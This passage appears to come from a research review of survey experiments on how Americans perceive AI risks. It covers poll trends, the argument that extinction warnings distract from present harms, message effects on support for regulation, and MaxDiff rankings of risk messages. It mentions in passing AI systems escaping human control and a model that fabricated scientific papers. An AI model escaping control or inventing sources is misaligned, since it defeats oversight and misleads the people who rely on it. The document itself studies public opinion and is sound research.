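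Expectations of harm rose later. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, 55% did, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and the September figure was 53%. Bentley University and Gallup found a similar rise, from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The two pollsters asked different questions, so only the direction of change is comparable.

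Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, a change far too large to be due to chance.

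The Existential Risk Observatory's figures were 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each survey had 300 people, so the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The later nine-point rise probably isn't, since its 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 15 points.

### The ceiling effect in numbers

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Eighty-six percent supported this, 9% opposed it, and about 5% had no opinion. A message could raise support by at most 14 points, or by about 5 if it won over everyone undecided but no opponents. The question mentioned only one drawback, and support could be lower in polls that make voters choose between policies. But 81% also put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business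 Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

Suppose a message persuades one in ten of the people who don't already agree:

gain = 0.10 × (100 − current support)

The same message would then have very different effects on different questions in the September poll.

| Answer | Already give it | Most a message could add | Gain if it persuades one in ten of the rest |
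|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important | 91% | 9 points | 0.9 points |
| Support independent safety standards | 86% | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| Guardrails for AI are very important | 74% | 26 points | 2.6 points |
| Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% | 27 points | 2.7 points |
| Very concerned about human survival | 38% | 62 points | 6.2 points |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | 70 points | 7.0 points |

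An ordinary survey experiment is very unlikely to detect a gain of 1.4 points. When support is near 86%, chance can produce a difference of about 3 points in either direction between groups of 1,000 people. Researchers would need roughly 9,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If support had started at 50%, the same message would have added 5 points, and an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would have detected it about six times in ten. An experiment may therefore find no effect on support for safety standards even when the message is persuasive, because most participants already supported them.

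Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring how strongly people feel. A message that moves someone from "somewhat" to "very" concerned raises the share who are very concerned (38%), but not the share who are at least somewhat concerned (73%). Researchers can also measure salience, which is so low for AI that it has plenty of room to rise.

Support for safety standards is already at 86%, which limits how much a message can raise it but leaves plenty of room for it to fall. If calling AI unreliable reassured people enough that one in ten supporters changed their minds, support would drop by 8.6 points, and an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would almost certainly detect it.

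## Do warnings about loss of control raise concern, and do they displace concern about bias?

Warnings about AI catastrophe make people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause one, at least in the minutes after they read the warning. In the three largest experiments on the question, these warnings had no consistent effect on how people rated harms such as bias and job loss. The evidence is weaker on whether such warnings draw lawmakers, funders and researchers away from present harms.

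### The distraction hypothesis

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Critics argued that such warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, a claim called the distraction hypothesis.

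That August, Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They argued that AI companies publish poor research about extinction that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

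Hanna and Bender also used an unreliability framing. They wrote that language models do not understand the text they produce, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase. This argument is separate from the one about attention, because whether a danger is real does not determine whether it distracts people from other dangers. The comparison with a toy has also become much harder to defend. Kestin and Soares (2026) noted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that by March 2026 AI systems were capable enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026, Bender still held that current AI shares little with the AI of science fiction, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

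A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, gave two reasons for the same view. First, the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other communities go unheard.

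Both reasons concern who has influence over policy, and neither depends on what ordinary people think. In the magazine *Noema*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued instead that people have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a society that attends to extinction will attend less to something else. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, singled this out as the only attempt among the critics to explain how distraction would work. Grunewald replied that the attention need not come from other harms of AI. It could come from an unrelated topic, or a frightening story about AI could make people more alert to all of its harms.

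### Replies to the critics

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they accept many false alarms so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the chance at about 1 in 100.

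A technology that might kill everyone calls for a stricter standard. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude comparison. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. By that standard, a critic could set aside warnings about AI only if confident that the risk is below about 1 in 10 million. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, which is 500,000 times higher.

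Price considers the objection that this rule would make us take any sufficiently lurid story seriously, however unlikely, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He replies that the problem doesn't arise here, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

The argument is a good reason not to dismiss the warnings as fearmongering, as *Nature* did. It doesn't show that heeding them takes no attention or resources from other problems. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends that one community work on both present and future risks. A critic could agree with his rule and still expect a legislature that spends a year on extinction risk to neglect biased hiring software.

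In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the critics' argument about distraction from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies steering discussion toward future risks, and politicians legislating for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

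They found little evidence for either. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the growth more simply than warnings of doom do. On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They concede some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do little to stop a system from escaping control, so someone who worries mainly about escape may not want to spend money on it.

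Most of the paper's evidence is individual cases, which critics could match with cases of their own. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Measuring whether warnings distract people from bias requires asking them, before or after a warning, what they think of both kinds of harm.

### Early tests of whether warnings work

The Existential Risk Observatory, which asks people to name likely causes of human extinction, was the first to test warnings about AI catastrophe on the public, and its questions covered only catastrophe. To learn which news items would raise awareness, it recruited 350 American adults on Prolific in April 2023 and divided them among seven surveys of 50. Participants in each survey read or watched one item about AI and extinction and answered the same questions before and after it.

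All three of the Observatory's measures rose in every survey. After items from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, about half of the participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. After two Fox News items, about 30% did. Average concern on a 0–10 scale rose by 0.7 points (a Fox News video) to 1.5 points (*The Economist* and CNN). The estimated chance of extinction rose most, by 11 percentage points, after a *Time* essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for shutting down AI development altogether. In an earlier round in December 2022, ten groups of 50 American and Dutch adults raised their average estimate from 13.5% to 20.3%.

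These tests are of historical interest because they ran before and during the wave of warnings in spring 2023, but they are weak evidence of how much a warning changes people's minds. They had no control group. The Observatory asked participants again what might cause extinction just after they had read about AI and extinction, so many would have named AI because it was fresh in their minds. Participants could also guess what answer the researchers hoped for.

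Comparisons between the news items are even weaker. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more, because over 80% of participants had some trust in the four more effective outlets, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in length, author and argument. With 50 people in each survey, even the gap between the highest and lowest of the seven results, 52% for *The Economist* and 30% for Fox News, has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 41 points.

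Kestin and Soares used the same before-and-after method, with the same weakness, at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

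The audience members chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting estimate was about ten times the median among AI researchers, who answered a slightly different question. Some may also have wanted to agree with the speaker. The most useful result is the difference between newcomers and experts. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody's rose and two people's fell. If the pattern holds elsewhere, warnings will have the most effect on people who have rarely heard them, but these groups are too small to establish it.

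Stories about present harms can raise concern too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which every story about harm from AI raised readers' concern. Stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics, because readers found them more vivid. This gives stories about present harms an advantage over warnings about human extinction, because journalists can interview real victims, such as a woman whom the police arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

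### Three experiments with a control group

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 ran on February 1, 2024, with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on May 21 with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on June 13 with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

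Each study randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate risks, or its benefits, depending on the group. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in answers would come from the content, not the writing.

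In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" a given harm. They later realized that this question mixed several judgments. Someone who believes that AI could help design a deadly virus but that governments will prevent it could truthfully give a high rating, because AI is capable of it, or a low one, because they don't expect it to happen. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures, which they call capability, likelihood and impact. The capability question kept its wording, so it still measures a mix of what people think AI can do and what they expect it to do.

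The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings. The numbers in brackets are p-values corrected for the many hypotheses tested in the studies, and a dash means the article gives no estimate.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
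| Capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made catastrophe more believable. The 0.28 increase in Study 1 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step. The effect appeared in two separate samples, four months apart, and remained significant after the correction. It was less clear on the ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 was about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 7% in Study 1.

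If catastrophe headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms in the table are positive, although only the one from Study 1 is significant after the correction. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, which is a poor reason to ignore it. People in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely, if anything. One possible explanation is that a biased hiring decision may seem just as likely as before but less serious next to human extinction, which would be a mild form of distraction.

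Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, since its estimate was 0.11 in the other direction. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the uncorrected p-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.18 to 0.40, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is very unlikely among the people in Study 3. However, half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas the people in Study 3 were American and rated every statement. A contrast effect among British readers could have gone unnoticed in Study 3.

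### Did people say what worried them?

Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, a finding repeated in the title of the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The ratings support the narrower conclusion that people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and thought those harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of immediate and existential harms about equally.

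None of the three questions measured how worried people were. Someone who puts the chance of biased hiring at 95% and the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry more about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that the results show only that people consider catastrophe less likely. On the impact question, people gave AI's benefits about the same rating as its dangers, so they evidently didn't take "significant" to mean "bad".

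Separate rating scales also measure attention only indirectly. A person can rate bias, job loss and extinction all at 9 out of 10, but a legislator with limited time for AI has to choose among them. Studies 1 and 2 included rankings that force such a choice, and Study 2 also asked about support for AI policies, but the article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. The experiments therefore show that warnings about catastrophe don't consistently lower people's ratings of other harms. They show much less about which harms hold people's attention, or about the effect of seeing such headlines every week for a year.

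### Bias is not the same as incompetence

The "immediate risks" in these experiments mixed several of the framings that need separating. According to Hoes and Gilardi, they included biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses. Deepfake pornography and job losses depend on software that works, and a biased system may be accurately copying human prejudice. Misinformation could come from a chatbot's mistake or from a chatbot that did what a propagandist asked.

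A reader could see five such headlines without learning that AI is bad at anything. The experiments therefore didn't test whether framing AI as unreliable, in the sense of incompetent, makes people less worried about powerful AI. Even their evidence on bias is indirect, because the main results combine bias with the other immediate harms, so a rise in concern about jobs could hide a fall in concern about bias.

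The article's main text doesn't estimate whether headlines about immediate harms make people less concerned about catastrophe. It does report the effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of immediate harms, but a commenter on the LessWrong post noted that one result doesn't imply the other.

There are good reasons to expect the two framings to have different effects. Hearing that AI might escape human control doesn't give people a reason to think that hiring software is fair. But hearing that AI can't count the letters in a word gives them a reason, though a poor one, to think that it will never outwit them. Messages about unreliability could therefore reduce concern about loss of control even if warnings about loss of control don't reduce concern about bias.

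Hoes and Gilardi's public data could partly show whether reading about AI's mistakes reduces fear of catastrophe, since the group that read about immediate harms also rated catastrophic risks. But that group read about a mixture of bias, misinformation and job loss, so a new analysis would show only their combined effect. Even if the mixture left fear of catastrophe unchanged, headlines about AI's stupid mistakes might still reduce it.

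### Lawmakers, funders and researchers

Hanna and Bender's complaint was mainly about regulators, and survey experiments can't test it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

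Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, publicly withdrew it when the Zurich study appeared, saying he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered separately whether warnings distract the public and whether they distract the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one observer's judgment, but it carries some weight because it contradicts his earlier position.

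The LessWrong post that quotes Narayanan argues the opposite, that campaigns about bias made it harder to get a hearing for warnings about loss of control. It claims the word "safety" became unwelcome in the Trump administration because officials associated it with those campaigns. The post offers no data for this.

Grunewald collected the most evidence on institutions, though it ends in late 2023. Biden's executive order came five months after the extinction statement and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November gives the critics more support, since three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to catastrophe. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021.

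Grunewald also used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and those about the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans toward the safety side, calls each of these strands of evidence weak. The search estimates would be wrong if another event, such as a lawsuit or a product launch, had changed interest in several topics at once.

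Research on AI safety offers a different test, since if concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms anywhere, it should do so there. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 papers on AI safety and found that none named Black communities. The share that mentioned harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold. But only 28 of the papers (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk. Most concerned what a model does, such as how it responds to attacks or to attempts to get around its safeguards, and 37% described no harm at all. The field therefore does neglect the people whom AI harms today, but it has too few papers about catastrophe for them to be the direct cause. Fear of catastrophe may still have attracted money and researchers to the technical work, an effect that can't be detected by counting topics.

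## Do risk framings change support for regulation, or only worry?

Warnings about AI raise support for regulating it, but by much less than they change beliefs about its dangers. In the two experiments that allow a comparison, support changed one-fifth to one-half as much as beliefs did. Favorable messages lower support by about as much as warnings raise it, or somewhat less. The messages tested were about jobs and energy use, and none described AI as unreliable.

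### Energy use and environmental rules

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment on 2,142 American adults from Prolific. They randomly assigned each person to read one of four short texts or nothing. Two were warnings about AI's electricity use, for example that adding AI to every Google search would take 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as Ireland uses. According to the other two, AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. One version of each message cited a scientist and the other a news article. The source made almost no difference, so the main results pool the two versions.

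Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The warning lowered the belief that AI would benefit the environment by 29.4 points, and the favorable text raised it by 20.5. Opinions about policy moved far less. Agreement that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation averaged 41.7 in the control group, and was 5.4 points higher after the warning and 4.2 points lower after the favorable text.

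In their abstract, Brodeur and colleagues write that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. They predicted the direction of each effect before collecting data, so they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Even so, the p-value for the drop in support was 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The rise in support after the warning had a p-value of 0.027, which would be 0.054 in a two-sided test.

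Brodeur and colleagues planned their sample to detect standardized effects of 0.2, but the effects on support for regulation were about half that. An experiment with 2,142 people would detect effects that small only about half the time. Both effects may still be real. Support was nearly 10 points higher among people who read the warning than among those who read the favorable text, and chance is very unlikely to explain that gap.

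The texts changed answers more when the question closely matched their topic. The favorable text, which was about saving energy in buildings, raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, more than three times its effect on support for regulation. The warning, which was about AI in general, had wider effects. It lowered expectations of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points and people's planned use of chatbots by 9.3 points, while the favorable text had no clear effect on either. The regulation question covered only environmental rules, so the experiment can't show whether worry about electricity makes people want safety testing.

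### Job losses and petitions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages about automation and AI on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced statement combined the two. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

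In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The first two effects are clear. The optimistic statement's effect had a p-value of 0.033 in the main analysis, which adjusts for age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but 0.095 in a simpler test without those adjustments.

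Wanting politicians to intervene did not always mean supporting particular laws. Participants could choose any number of nine policies, including a universal income, stronger rules for AI and social media, and a tax on firms that use robots. All three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, the optimistic one about as much as the pessimistic one. But readers of the pessimistic statement chose the robot tax clearly more often than readers of the optimistic one. An advocate who looked only at the general question would therefore overestimate how much the warning raised support for specific rules.

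Battiston and colleagues also wrote three petitions on Change.org, one to match each statement. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced statement by 3.5, while the pessimistic statement had no detectable effect. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", therefore fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one.

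Across all groups, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website. The polling company did not allow a link beside the question, so participants saw it only on the last screen, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning leads more people to actually sign.

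The effects on opinion also faded. About two months later, the researchers resurveyed 2,991 participants and found no differences between the groups, either in whether they wanted politicians to intervene (p = 0.80) or in support for any specific policy. This smaller sample could have missed a remaining effect of two or three points, but it would probably have detected one of 6.7 points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government collapsed, so participants had heard a lot of other political news.

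### Do worry and support move together?

The table shows each message's effect on beliefs and on policy support. The energy figures are in points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the jobs figures are in percentage points.

| Message | Change in belief or worry | Change in policy support |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses too much energy | 29.4 lower belief that AI helps the environment | 5.4 higher for stricter environmental regulation |
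| AI saves energy | 20.5 higher belief that AI helps the environment | 4.2 lower for stricter environmental regulation |
| AI destroys jobs | 12.1 more people mention job losses | 6.7 more want politicians to intervene |
| AI has mixed effects on jobs | 5.5 more people mention job losses | 4.0 more want politicians to intervene |
| AI creates jobs | 2.9 fewer people mention job losses | 2.6 fewer want politicians to intervene |

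Worry and support moved in the same direction every time. The ratio between them is much less certain, because the two experiments measured worry differently. In the jobs experiment, participants wrote their arguments for or against political intervention, and an AI model sorted them by type. A participant who feared losing her job but gave only other arguments would not count as worried about job losses.

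Worry and support moved together, but that also doesn't show that worry produced the support. In the pessimistic statement, the politician promised to protect workers, and readers may have liked the promise without becoming more anxious. To separate the effects of the warning and the proposed policy, researchers would have to vary them independently. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that ran in June 2026, was at least designed to score expectations about jobs, support for AI rules and support for redistribution separately. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policies in their second study, but their article concentrates on perceived risks.

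Worry and support are also correlated across people. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, participants chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, expected it to affect them personally, or found its consequences for society unpredictable. This last view differs from thinking AI unreliable, since someone can expect AI to work perfectly and still not know how it will affect society.

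### Warnings compared with favorable messages

In the energy experiment, the warning and the favorable text changed support for regulation by nearly the same amount, 5.4 and 4.2 points. In the jobs experiment, the pessimistic statement raised support for political intervention by 6.7 points, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. A ceiling effect can't explain this difference, because 64% of the control group already wanted intervention, which left less room for a rise than for a fall. The net rise equals nearly one in five of the people who would not otherwise have wanted politicians to intervene, and the net fall equals about one in 25 of those who would have.

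The warning's advantage is uncertain. By a rough calculation, the difference between 6.7 and 2.6 is only borderline statistically significant, and the results varied by country. Among Americans, the pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.3 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 5.7. Among Italians, the pessimistic statement raised support by 10.8 points and the optimistic one barely changed it. In Germany, neither statement had a significant effect. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the countries, so some of this variation may be chance.

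The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. In a population as worried as the one in recent American polls, a reassuring message could therefore persuade more people than a warning could.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier experiment, run before ChatGPT existed, in which a national sample read texts that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. People who read the social-progress text were more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Images, including pictures of menacing AIs from films, had no effect on opinion. The gap between the two groups doesn't show how much the Pandora's box text raised support for a ban and how much the social-progress text lowered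 it.

### When people report their own change

The most striking figure on support for regulation comes from a study with a much weaker design, Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risks, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the survey, including the reading. Twenty were Wilson's friends and family, and the rest came from Prolific.

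Wilson had no control group and did not measure participants' opinions before the reading. The survey asked whether the reading had changed their views on federal regulation of the AI industry. The possible answers were less supportive, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more supportive, so three of the five options indicated increased support and only one indicated a decrease.

To say accurately whether a text changed their support for regulation, people would have to remember how strong that support was before reading it and judge how much of any difference came from the text. Many will answer an easier question instead, such as whether they agree with what they read. A man who has wanted strict rules for years might choose "much more supportive" to show that he agrees with the author, even though his opinion hasn't changed.

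The jobs experiment avoided this problem by asking everyone the same question and comparing randomly assigned groups. The share who wanted politicians to intervene rose from 64% to about 71% with the pessimistic statement. Wilson's 80% measures something somewhat different, because it includes people who already supported intervention and became firmer, while the seven-point rise does not. Even with a generous allowance for those people, the 80% would be a poor guide to how many minds the texts changed.

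Wilson also overstates what the statistics show. The study reports a Cohen's f of 0.176 for support and describes it as a small-to-moderate effect of the reading. But Cohen's f measures how much the four groups differed, so it would be the same if everyone had answered one step lower. The differences were also small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.40), with only 25 people reading each text.

Asking the same question before and after a message is better than asking people to report their own change, even without a control group. Kestin and Soares did this at their Harvard event. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about six points. A median can jump when a few people near the middle change their answers, so the 20-point rise doesn't mean that a typical listener moved by 20 points. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should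 be a global priority, which measures concern, not policy support.

### Messages about errors and bias

The energy warning and the pessimistic statement about jobs both assume that AI works and that people will use it widely. They are closest to an everyday-harm framing. Two of Wilson's texts mention Meta's Galactica, an AI model that made up scientific papers, but they argue about loss of control and use the model as an early sign that developers can't control what their systems do.

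The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to testing an unreliability framing. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested 32 short messages in three online surveys of 7,867 American adults in total. Control groups read no message. Two messages in the first survey described AI systems that can't recognize their own misleading results. Two in the second survey, called "garbage in = garbage out", began "AI is only as good as the data it's trained on" and explained that AI trained on biased or incomplete data repeats and intensifies the bias, which harms Black, Brown and low-income communities most.

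These messages combine error with bias, so they are an imperfect test of the effect of calling AI incompetent. The "garbage in" messages also pair a description of AI with a call for stricter rules about training data, just as the politician in the jobs experiment promised policies.

The "garbage in" messages lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 3% compared with the control group and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by about 3% to 7%, depending on the version and the question. Some of these differences were significant at the usual level and others only at the looser 0.10 level. The FrameWorks Institute also asked about policies, such as letting people sue companies whose AI products harm them and requiring yearly checks for bias, but the graphs it published to support its recommendations cover only what people understood about AI. In its one-on-one interviews, some people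 suggested more government regulation after reading that AI amplifies society's biases, but the interviews had no control group.

Even unpublished results on policy might be inconclusive. An equal split among the 32 messages and three control groups would leave about 225 people in each. If a message about errors changed policy support by a standardized effect of 0.1, about as much as the energy texts did, comparing two groups of that size would detect the change less than one time in five. The surveys are also older than the 2026 publication date suggests. FrameWorks dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023 but also writes that focus groups in August 2023 helped shape the messages, so at least one of these dates must be wrong. Either way, participants were judging much weaker AI systems than people use now.

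## Which risk messages do people find most compelling?

When Americans choose among short messages about AI's dangers, they prefer those about jobs and children and rank those about human extinction last. The study that found this included no message calling AI unreliable. In a separate survey, people found an argument about AI's errors at least as convincing as any other argument for regulation. Both studies asked people to judge messages, and a message they rate highly may still change few opinions.

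### How a MaxDiff test works

MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) is a ranking method. Each question shows a few messages, and participants must pick the most and least compelling. Researchers vary the set from question to question until every message has appeared several times.

Suppose researchers want to compare six messages about AI, on scams, fake videos, extinction, privacy, electricity bills and cheating at school. A participant first sees the messages about scams, privacy, extinction and cheating, and picks scams as the most compelling and cheating as the least. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, because scams beat the other three messages, and privacy and extinction both beat cheating. A later question may show how she ranks privacy against extinction.

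If 100 people each answer three questions like this, the researchers can arrange for each message to appear 200 times. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

These invented results show how the score works.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 90 | 20 | +0.35 |
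| Fake videos | 70 | 40 | +0.15 |
| Extinction | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Privacy | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 24 | 60 | −0.18 |
| Cheating at school | 16 | 80 | −0.32 |

The extinction and privacy messages both score zero, but the extinction message divided people, while the privacy message left most of them indifferent. A campaigner who needs a small group of committed volunteers might do better with the extinction message, despite the equal scores.

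The scores also add up to zero, because every question produces one best pick and one worst pick. One message will rank first and another last whether all six would move people to act or none would. MaxDiff therefore compares the messages with each other but doesn't measure their effect relative to showing no message.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used MaxDiff to measure which messages would most motivate people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and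 existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling more often than as most compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

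Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the results when it puts existential risk last "across all demographics". Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34.

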